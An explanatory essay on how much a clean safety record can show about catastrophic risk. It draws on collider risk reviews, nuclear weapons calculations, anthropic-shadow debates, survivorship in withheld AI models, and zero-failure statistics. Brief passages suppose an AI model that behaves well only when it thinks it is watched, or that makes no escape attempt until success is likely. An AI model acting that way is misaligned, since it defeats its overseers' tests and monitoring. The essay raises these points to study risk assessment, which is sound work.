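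Kent also estimated what limit would be consistent with existing policy. British guidelines on nuclear waste aimed to keep the annual risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Six billion people is about a billion times as many, so the matching limit for global catastrophe is about $10^{-15}$ per year. Counting future generations lowers it to $10^{-22}$, assuming the population stays near ten billion for another billion years.

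These limits are easier to dispute than the 120 deaths. Kent concedes that they leave out the benefits of research, which might include a small chance of a discovery that saves many lives. A cost-benefit argument could justify running RHIC, but it would be an argument for accepting a risk, and the public had heard that there was none worth mentioning. Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, perhaps one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

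Kent's main objection was that nobody had set a limit on acceptable risk beforehand. Compton's three in a million was one man's figure, and the Brookhaven reviewers calculated their bounds before deciding how to describe them. Kent wanted a limit generally agreed in advance, and a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment. Without these, a review can look like an attempt to justify a decision the laboratory has already made.

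### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report which concludes that some catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the report's argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with $A$ true or with $A$ false, and these cases don't overlap, so

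$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A).$$

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

The report gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the risk if its argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, then the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Estimating $P(X \mid A)$ more carefully would hardly change the total risk.

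Nearly any value for the risk given a flawed argument will raise the total, because there is almost no room below the report's figure of one in a billion and a great deal above it. If the figure were moderate, an error could just as easily have made it too high. The formula also softens Kent's requirement slightly, since an assumption can have a greater chance of being wrong than $p_0$ if catastrophe would still be unlikely in that case.

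Ord and colleagues first looked at retractions to find out how often arguments fail. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. The rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, according to a statistical model, if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Most retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest mistakes. A paper can be badly wrong without being retracted, so the group treated the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, while allowing that physics might do better than medicine.

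"Probing the Improbable" uses hospital drug charts to estimate how often people make arithmetic errors when they have strong reasons to be careful. About 1–2% of doses were wrong. The paper takes one in a thousand as a reasonable error rate for a simple calculation by a risk analyst, who has more time to check. Another study found errors in about 11% of statistical results in samples of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding or copying.

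None of these figures comes from risk assessments, for which Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics. They also measure different kinds of error, but the two unknowns in the formula have to refer to the same kind. If $A$ counts as failing whenever there is a copying mistake, then failures are common but mostly harmless. For example, the published version of Kent's own critique mistakenly doubled the weakest Moon bound. Kent corrected this only in 2015, and the correction did not affect the argument. A flaw that destroys the reasoning is rarer and much more worrying. An analyst who combines the high frequency of small errors with the danger from large ones will exaggerate the risk.

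The collider reviews made at least one substantial error, which was to treat the survival of the Earth as unbiased evidence. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published this objection. Their corrected bound was still below one in a trillion per year, so in this case the conclusion held even though the argument for it was unsound.

Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument. At a one in 10,000 chance of error per step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far larger than the bound at the end of the calculation. For the LHC they asked what one would have to believe for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people, then

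$$P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A) \leq \frac{1{,}000}{6.5 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 like CERN's had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. "Probing the Improbable" argues that nobody should assume so low a figure without justifying it, and concludes that CERN's safety report shouldn't be the last word.

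### Mangano's objection

Ord presented this reasoning at an Oxford conference in July 2008, shortly before CERN switched on the LHC. Michelangelo Mangano, who had just published the black hole analysis with Giddings, was in the audience. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Götterdämmerung*, Mangano objected furiously that one could apply a 1-in-1,000 chance of error "to everything". Ord answered that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's survival, because people can remedy the consequences of other experiments. When the reporter asked if he could name another experiment to which it would apply, Ord hesitated and said no.

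Ord's answer explains why the stakes have to be high, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. Mangano could reply that anything might destroy the world if our understanding of physics is wrong. Ord and colleagues discuss the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way that could end the world, so it seems no more likely to do so than *not* dropping the pencil, and the two tiny risks cancel. Strangelets and black holes, however, were at least specific mechanisms that physicists had proposed. The formula therefore counts against an activity only when somebody has a reason to give $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$ an appreciable value, and most of the disagreement about the LHC was about that number. Ord told Reason afterwards that his overall estimate of disaster was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. At 6.5 billion people, that is between 6,500 and 650,000 expected deaths.

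The LHC has since operated for years without harm. That can't settle who was right, because even if the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, a safe outcome was 99.99% likely.

Mangano's own work is a good example of how to reduce the risk of argument error. The black hole analysis combined three arguments, from evaporation, electric charge and the survival of dense stars, and a disaster would require all three to fail. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and the failures are independent, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million.

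Independence is difficult to establish, though. Suppose in one case out of ten, whatever undermines the first argument also undermines the second. The chance that both fail is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the arguments were independent. Kent had warned that the theoretical and empirical cases for RHIC were connected in this way, because the empirical bounds relied on some of the same theory. The usual arguments for an AI model's safety have a similar weakness. If a model behaves well only when it believes people are watching, its test results and its monitored deployment record could both be misleading for the same reason.

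### Two calculations by bomb designers

Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model that applies it to the case may leave something out, or the arithmetic may be wrong. American nuclear weapons research offers examples of both a correct calculation and a mistaken one.

During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, setting off a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. In a 1946 report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that fusion would produce with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. Where they didn't know a quantity, they chose the most dangerous plausible value. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they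 came into contact. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at the worst point. Reaching such temperatures would take bombs far larger than any then under consideration, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, later said that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible" and had never been a matter of probabilities, as AI Impacts reports. Compton had reportedly said that the calculated chance was slightly below three in a million. Kent found nothing in the 1946 report from which to derive that number, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up. In the notation of Ord and colleagues, Bethe was giving $P(X \mid A) = 0$, which still allows some risk if the physics was mistaken. The report allows for a "distant"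 chance that the atmosphere could burn in a less simple way than its model covers, and ends by calling further work highly desirable.

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers had predicted a yield of roughly 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They had counted on the lithium-6 in its fuel and expected the lithium-7 to do almost nothing, but in the explosion lithium-7 produced large amounts of tritium, which fed the fusion reaction. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, so most of it was lithium-7. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, put the number of islanders overexposed to radiation at about 665. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

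The Castle Bravo designers were experts who knew the stakes were high, and their theory was adequate, but their model left out a lithium reaction. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, is glad that the error was in the lithium calculation rather than the nitrogen one. This wasn't only luck, because pessimistic assumptions had given the nitrogen calculation a margin for error. But pessimism about the reactions included in a calculation doesn't protect against one that was left out. Similarly, an assessor of an AI model can assume the worst about every dangerous ability that testers have found and still miss one that nobody has thought to look for.

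### A one in a million claim about AI

Suppose a developer argues from the clean record of its earlier models that a new model has at most a one in a million chance of killing everyone. Following Kent's rule, take one in a million as the risk if the argument is sound. For it to be sound, the record has to meet the conditions on exposure, detection and carry-over. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one of these conditions fails badly, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if so. Then

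$$P(X) = 10^{-6} \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-4}.$$

The total risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed bound. If ten times as much deployment cut the claimed bound to 1 in 10 million, the total risk would fall by less than 1%. The table gives the result for other values, along with the expected deaths out of eight billion people.

| Chance the argument is unsound | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Resulting risk | Expected deaths |
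|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2 in a million | 16,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 100 | 80 million |

These inputs are only illustrations, and people disagree most about the second column, which is roughly the risk someone would assign to the new model without having heard the developer's argument. If they consider AI catastrophe about as plausible as killer strangelets, they can enter a tiny number, and the claimed bound will barely change. But AI Impacts cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5–10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Although that estimate was for AI in general and not for a single release, anyone who starts near it would need extraordinary confidence in the developer's argument before accepting a bound of one in a million.

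Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, concludes that people who dismiss a catastrophic risk need a much stronger case than people who ask for it to be taken seriously, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In response to a *Nature* editorial that called talk of AI doomsday fearmongering, Price, a philosopher, asks whether such critics have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong. One of Price's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the rate to be nearer 1 in 100.

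Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very rough ceiling for AI. By Kent's method, that would still mean 800 expected deaths. The principle shows only how much evidence it takes to dismiss the risk, and can't show that the risk is high. Price relies on the fact that leading researchers are worried about AI to distinguish it from the many other disasters somebody could imagine.

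In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares the 1946 Los Alamos report's call for further work with a sentence in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". In both cases, Häggström says, the people in charge went ahead anyway. The comparison is a little unfair to Los Alamos, because its report dates from the year after the Trinity test and was partly about much larger bombs. The Los Alamos physicists also had a quantitative theory of why the disaster couldn't happen, and OpenAI had no equivalent.

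Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of GPT-5 killing everyone would amount to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he doesn't treat this as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses. He also thinks the lack of a disaster so far is poor evidence that companies' safety tests work, because the models haven't yet been capable enough to seriously challenge those tests.

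A small risk accepted for each release can also add up to a large risk over many. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole, given what AI might achieve. If companies instead accepted a 2% chance from each new model, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be $0.98^{35}$, or about 49%. This assumes that the risks are independent. If the danger came from a single flaw common to all the models, surviving the early releases would be some evidence that the flaw was absent, unless it could do serious harm only in a model more capable than any released so far.

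## Survival as evidence, and other selection effects

Surviving a danger is usually some evidence that the danger was small. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that this inference fails when a disaster would leave nobody to notice it. However often disasters destroy planets, anyone who counts them lives on a planet that has escaped so far. On this view, our survival can't even rule out that vacuum decay sterilises a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years and that the Earth has been extraordinarily lucky, in which case we'd have no reason to expect the luck to last.

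This was their objection to the cosmic-ray arguments that rested on the Earth's survival. If it is right, a clean history gives no evidence about the worst outcomes from either colliders or AI. Several philosophers and forum writers have since argued that it is wrong.

### A bound from the Earth's late formation

Tegmark and Bostrom first looked for objects whose destruction would not have prevented us from existing. If cosmic rays could turn planets into black holes or strange matter, some of our neighbours should have collapsed. A collapsed planet would keep its mass, so astronomers would still detect its pull on the others, but every planet from Mercury to Neptune is intact after 4.6 billion years. But a nearby collapse might have killed us too. Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, thinks the energy released would probably sterilise the whole solar system, in which case we were bound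 to find our neighbours intact. Planets around other stars, and stars more than ten billion years old, are better evidence because they are further away.

None of this helps with vacuum decay. The bubble expands at the speed of light, so we would see it destroy another place only at the moment it destroyed us. For this case Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed. Suppose a region of space survives for a time $t$ with probability $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the average time before a catastrophe. If $\tau$ is short, few regions last long, and nearly all observers will live on planets that formed early. Let $f(t)$ be the rate at which habitable planets form at time $t$ after the Big Bang, which astronomers can estimate. The formation dates that observers find for their own planets then follow the distribution

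$$f^*(t) \propto f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

The calculation doesn't depend on how long observers usually take to evolve, which is unknown. If they take a further time $t_o$, their region must survive until $t + t_o$, which has probability $e^{-t/\tau} \times e^{-t_o/\tau}$. The second factor is the same for planets of every formation date, so it cancels when the distribution is rescaled to add up to one.

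The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if catastrophes were frequent. The chance of it forming this late is below 5% if the mean time between catastrophes, $\tau$, is less than 2.5 billion years, below 1% if it is less than 1.6 billion, and below 0.1% if it is less than 1.1 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen at most about once per billion years. They assumed a constant rate and used a model of planet formation whose uncertainty could shift the results by perhaps 20%, but neither would change the bound's rough size.

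As Sandberg points out, this bound doesn't depend on how the catastrophe works. It covers any event that strikes at random and permanently removes observers, including events nobody has thought of. That makes it less vulnerable than most of the collider arguments to a mechanism that the physicists overlooked.

Tegmark and Bostrom's bound does not cover disasters that become possible only once somebody has developed a technology, such as their examples of nuclear annihilation and engineered microorganisms. They could extend the bound to colliders because similar collisions had been happening in nature all along, but the training of large neural networks does not happen in nature. If every civilisation that built advanced AI died of it within ten years, the Earth would still have formed when it did, so its formation date is no evidence about that risk. The closest threat to AI that the bound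 does cover is "a hostile space-colonizing robot race" built by somebody else, which is on their list of external threats.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the argument to disasters that could have killed everyone but were not certain to. The shadow is the set of past events we could not observe because they would have prevented our existence. The basic calculation had appeared in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007).

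Let $P$ be the probability that a catastrophe happens in some past period, and $Q$ the probability that humans survive it if it does. Someone who exists now knows that either it didn't happen, which has probability $1 - P$, or it happened and people survived, which has probability $PQ$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that we exist, is

$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}.$$

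The example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which on one speculative account left only about 1,000 people alive. If such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in any million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one, the formula gives $0.05/0.55$, or 1 in 11. The true probability is 5.5 times higher, a ratio that Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter. This ratio grows without limit as $Q$, the chance of survival, approaches zero. They concluded that the historical record is no guide to the probability of a disaster that nobody could survive.

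They expected the bias to matter for hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors and whose frequency we know mainly from records on Earth. For example, if a 100-kilometre asteroid had struck in the last million years, we wouldn't exist to find its crater. Evidence from beyond Earth avoids the bias. Astronomers can count asteroids through telescopes, and the resulting estimate doesn't depend on our ancestors having survived past impacts.

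Ćirković and colleagues mostly left man-made risks aside, because deep history contains little information about them. Sandberg applies the idea to nuclear war, which has come close several times. In 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into the American early warning system's computer, and in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov departed from protocol during a false alarm. In Sandberg's model, the world moves at random between levels of international tension, and the highest level can lead to a war that leaves no observers. Even if tension is as likely to rise as to fall at each step, survivors see a history in which it fell more often than it rose. Sandberg concludes that estimates based on the historical record may be too low. But the size of the error depends on how likely the worst crises are to end in war, which survivors can't infer from their past.

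### Jack and Jill

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the figure of 5.5 comes from asking the wrong question. If the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2, survivors will probably find that eruptions happened in about 1 period in 11. But survivors know the record and want to infer the chance. If they find that eruptions happened in 1 period in 11, Thomas concludes that they should infer a chance of about 1 in 11.

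Both statements can be true, as this example shows. Jack's ancestors lived through 11 periods with exactly one eruption. Jack knows that people have a 10% chance of surviving any eruption, and wants to compare two hypotheses about how likely eruptions are.

| | If the chance per period is 1 in 2 | If it is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Exactly one eruption, given that they survive | 39% | 10% |
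| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The second row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Among survivors, a record with one eruption is about four times as likely if eruptions are frequent, so on its own this row suggests that the danger is greater than the record implies. But the first row favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1, because people rarely survive 11 periods if eruptions are frequent and deadly. Together, the two rows favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1. The ratio would be the same if eruptions never killed anybody, because the 10% chance of surviving the one eruption is a factor in both columns and cancels out.

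Thomas calls leaving out the first row a form of base-rate neglect. A defender of the shadow would say that Jack has to leave it out, because he could only have observed survival. Thomas responds by introducing Jill, a Martian whose existence doesn't depend on the Earth's volcanoes. She could have found everyone on Earth dead, so she can clearly count human survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. If Jack and Jill tell each other everything they know, the only remaining difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Neither fact is relevant to volcanoes, so they should reach the same conclusion.

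A popular analogy for the shadow is a net with six-inch holes, which can't show whether a pond contains smaller fish. Thomas replies that this is true only because the size of the holes normally doesn't depend on the fish in the pond. If somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes would be evidence that the pond has no small fish. Jack's existence is like the second net, because whether anyone is alive after 11 periods depends on how often volcanoes erupt.

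If Thomas is right, Tegmark and Bostrom discarded good evidence. The chance that our region of space would survive for the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang is $e^{-13.7/\tau}$, with $\tau$ in billions of years. Our survival would therefore put $\tau$ above about 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence, compared with the 2.5 billion they obtained from the Earth's formation date. At 99.9% confidence the bound would be about 2 billion years, nearly twice their 1.1 billion. The collider reviewers could also have counted the Earth's survival as evidence, and Tegmark and Bostrom would have been wrong to call that an error.

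### Rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers have no agreed rule for what to infer from one's own existence. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) describes the self-sampling assumption, which says that people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers in some suitable reference class. The rival self-indication assumption gives extra weight to possible worlds that contain more observers. The two rules disagree about many puzzles, and one might expect at least one of them to support the anthropic shadow.

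Taylor (2023), in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, applied both rules to the Cold War. In Taylor's example, the chance that the war would end in extinction was either 99% or 10%, and the two seemed equally likely beforehand. The world would have survived with probability 1% in the first case and 90% in the second. Given that the world did survive, both rules give odds of 90 to 1 that the risk was the lower one. The rules agree because every history in the example in which people survive has the same number of people. Taylor had expected the self-sampling assumption to support anthropic shadow, and changed position after doing the calculation.

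In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford (2022) found that the anthropic shadow works if there are a great many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. Somebody is then sure to be in our position however common catastrophes are, so our existence is no evidence that they are rare. But it isn't clear what "the same point" would mean for aliens whose planets and evolution differ from ours. Crisford also found that the effect doesn't hold under a broader reference class, and considers that a good reason to distrust it.

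Thomas's argument also has a contestable premise, which is that Jill should set her confidence in an eruption equal to its known chance, without adjusting for how many people each outcome would leave alive. We all reason about coins this way, and Thomas thinks it would be strange if we had to work out a coin flip's distant effects on the world's population before betting on it.

### What a survivor should do

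Crisford also argues from decisions alone, without using these rules. A player picks at random between two guns that look the same, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and has to play again. Someone who thinks that survival carries no information should be indifferent between keeping the gun and switching. But players who always keep their first gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who always switch survive both about once in 1,000 games, because they have to survive the dangerous gun once.

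In a comment on Crisford's post, Jonas Moss objected that people who can only observe survival should condition every calculation on having survived. Moss later withdrew the argument, and it is hard to see how it could help the player, who would still do much better by keeping the gun. A government deciding how much to spend on asteroid defence is in a similar position. If it has correctly counted the impacts in the geological record, the anthropic shadow gives it no reason to multiply the result by 5.5.

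Turchin and two anonymous coauthors still defend the anthropic shadow. They accept that we are more likely to find ourselves in a universe where the shadow is weak, but argue that some minimum level of danger may be common to all habitable planets. They also accept that the shadow makes little practical difference to natural risks. In their toy example, each Earth-like planet has a 50% chance of being sterilised every 100 million years. The Earth's chance of lasting 4.5 billion years would have been $2^{-45}$, or about 1 in 35 trillion, yet people could still expect roughly another 100 million years.

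Some writers worry about "anthropic fragility", the possibility that some catastrophe is long overdue and that a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. Their main example is runaway global warming. The warning about new actions is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the anthropic shadow, the selection effect that hides catastrophes we couldn't have survived. If nobody has taken an action before, we could learn little about its effects from the historical record even if we had watched from another planet. Likewise, the past is a poor guide to the dangers of a new AI model mainly because nothing like it was running then.

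### Four years of survival

The dispute about the shadow makes very little difference for AI, because four years is too short for survival to be strong evidence on either view. Suppose AI had carried a 10% chance of human extinction in every year since late 2022. The chance of surviving four such years is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. If Thomas is right, our survival should reduce the odds of that hypothesis, compared with no risk at all, by about a third, whereas if the shadow is real, it should not reduce them. With an annual risk of 1%, the chance of surviving is 96%, and the two views lead to almost the same conclusion.

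The shadow is also irrelevant to most of these catastrophes. An event that killed thousands of people, which meets Clymer and colleagues' definition, would leave billions of witnesses, and a lasting loss of human control might leave everyone alive. Suppose a disaster killed one person in a hundred, or about 80 million people. If we treat $Q$ as a random person's chance of surviving, it is 0.99, and the overconfidence parameter can't be greater than $1/0.99$, or about 1.01. So even by the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, we can take the absence of such a disaster almost at face value.

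Failed attempts at something worse would be visible as well. If an AI system tried to escape its developers' control and they stopped it, people would be around to describe it, and there would probably be logs. An absence of failed attempts would be reassuring about extinction if total disasters were the rare extreme of a larger number of partial ones, as the worst earthquakes are. It would be much less reassuring about a system that made no attempt until it was likely to succeed. This problem comes from the order in which failures happen, and it would be just as serious for Jill watching from Mars.

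### Models that companies hold back

A more ordinary selection effect distorts the AI record much more. During the Second World War, as Sandberg recounts, the statistician Abraham Wald studied bullet holes in aircraft returned from missions. He advised putting armour where the returning planes had no holes, because planes hit there had not come back. The public record of AI has a similar gap because it covers only the models that companies decided to release.

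Suppose a company trains 20 models, four of which would do serious harm in public use. Its tests stop three of those four, along with two of the 16 harmless ones. The company releases the other 15, of which one is dangerous (about 7%), and holds back five, of which three are dangerous (60%). Even a perfect record of what happened after release would cover only the released models. Anyone who applied that record to a model the company had held back would underestimate the chance that it was dangerous by a factor of nine.

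Companies held back models in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that was apparently more powerful than Mythos, its leading model. OpenAI was meanwhile slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, meaning the ability to do very serious damage through hacking.

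How much withholding a model biases the record depends on why it was withheld. Astra was held back because of its danger, as in the example of the 20 models. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release and that Model 2 was one of these. If so, the decision not to release Model 2 was not a sign of danger, and leaving it out doesn't make the public record look safer than it should. The record is still a poor guide to Model 2 because the released models were weaker.

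The selection is less of a problem for predicting the next *released* model. If a company screens its next model as well as it screened earlier ones, the earlier releases are a fair comparison, and the 7% in the example is the right figure to start from. In that case the record measures the models and the tests together, so the inference depends on whether the tests will work as well on a stronger model. Anthropic's report gives a reason to doubt that they will. The company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

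Model 2 has a deployment record of its own if internal use counts. Axios reports that people at Anthropic use it heavily, as they do Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data. This record contains little evidence about misuse, because staff are unlikely to ask for help with a weapon or a fraud. It is more relevant to what a model might do on its own initiative, since an agent working on a developer's code may have opportunities that a public chatbot lacks. But the record comes from one company, and outsiders know only what that company chooses to publish.

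An example from Thomas suggests a remedy. A researcher finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher looked for people who were still alive. If the researcher had chosen the ten at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. A developer could similarly commit, before testing a model, to publish what happens during the model's internal use, whether or not it later releases the model.

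## What statistics can conclude from zero failures

Suppose the deployment record is unfiltered, would include any catastrophe that had occurred, and contains none. A statistician can then calculate how high the true rate of catastrophe could still be. The calculation takes one line of algebra, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as one trial.

### The rule of three

If each trial has a probability $p$ of failure, and the trials are independent, then $n$ trials will all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability exactly 5%:

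$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives the rule of three:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For the cook's 60 eggs, this is $3/60$, or 5%. The bound rises slowly as the confidence level increases, with the 3 becoming 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%.

A trillion conversations without a catastrophe would give a bound of three in a trillion on the risk per conversation. If the clean record has $n$ conversations and the next model will have $N$, the bound on that model's total risk is roughly $3N/n$, as long as that is small. To get this down to Clymer and colleagues' example limit of 0.1%, the record would need 3,000 times as many conversations as the next model will have, or 3,000 trillion if that model will have a trillion. At ChatGPT's 2025 rate of use, collecting them would take more than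 3,000 years, even if every prompt counted as a conversation.

Now suppose that those trillion conversations took place with 20 different models, and count models instead. The bound is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139,$$

or about 14% per model. (With so few trials, the shortcut $3/n$ is slightly too high, at 15%.) The table applies the same formula to other ways of counting the same history. The numbers of models and families are illustrative.

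| Unit of exposure | Trials without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 1 trillion | 3 in a trillion |
| Model | 20 | 14% |
| Family of similar models | 5 | 45% |
| Year | 4 | 53% |

The right unit to count depends on the source of the randomness. If a catastrophe requires a user to stumble on one of a few disastrous inputs, each conversation is an independent trial and the first row is relevant. If it depends on whether training happened to give a model a dangerous aim, each model is only one trial. A billion more conversations with a model that lacks the aim would give us no evidence about whether the next model will have it. If models in the same family inherit the same aims, there are even fewer independent trials.

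Engineers face a similar choice when measuring the reliability of flight-control software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this software is most likely to cause an accident during take-off or landing, so it may be more sensible to state its reliability per flight than per hour. On long flights, a per-hour measure would count many safe hours of cruising, when an accident is less likely.

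### Even odds of another clean period

The rule of three gives a bound, but someone deciding whether to release a model may want the probability that the next period will be clean too. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this for critical software. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$, and that the software has run for a time $t_0$ without one. Their case of "complete ignorance" amounts to treating every value of $\lambda$ as equally likely beforehand. After the clean run, Bayes' rule gives $\lambda$ the probability density $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The software survives a further time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$ for a given $\lambda$, and averaging over the possible values gives

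$$\int_0^\infty t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this is one half, so a failure-free period gives only even odds of another equally long one. Without other evidence, someone who wants even odds that software will run for a billion hours without failing must first watch it run that long without failing.

After four years without an AI catastrophe, the formula gives a 20% chance of one in the fifth. That estimate isn't credible, since the formula would give the same chance of catastrophe to a new design of toaster that had been on sale for four years. We dismiss it for the toaster because we know how toasters work and can't see how one could do so much damage. The formula is useful because it separates that kind of knowledge from the record. If somebody believes the risk from the next model is one in a million, nearly all of their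 confidence must come from something other than four years without disaster.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a thousand hours of testing adds so little evidence that an assessor can be confident of a median time to failure of a million hours only by essentially believing in that figure before the test begins. They accept that strong prior beliefs can be legitimate, but only those with a scientific basis.

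One possible basis is that the developer's methods have always worked before. If a method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and every success rate seemed equally likely at the start, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. For 20 safe models this is $21/22$, which leaves a 4.5% chance that the next model is unsafe. This figure is an average over the possible rates, so it is lower than the 14% upper bound. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this kind of calculation was probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody had a convincing measure of similarity between two pieces of software.

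Fixing problems as they are found makes a system more reliable, but the gains tend to shrink. Littlewood and Strigini looked at failure data from a command and control system that was repaired this way. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the rest take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. On a million copies running continuously, such a fault would cause about 200 errors a year. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and only another long period of use seems able to rule this out.

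### How long a test would take

Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by calculating how long a test would have to run. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered an aircraft system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this standard fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for a failure to 114 years, but few projects could afford even ten copies.

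Ten million copies of a model running at once would complete $10^{10}$ hours in about six weeks. So the classic reason for saying that nobody can measure such small failure rates does not apply to a widely used chatbot, at least for failures that occur at random in separate conversations. But a company gets this much testing only by releasing the model, and the extra copies help only if they fail independently.

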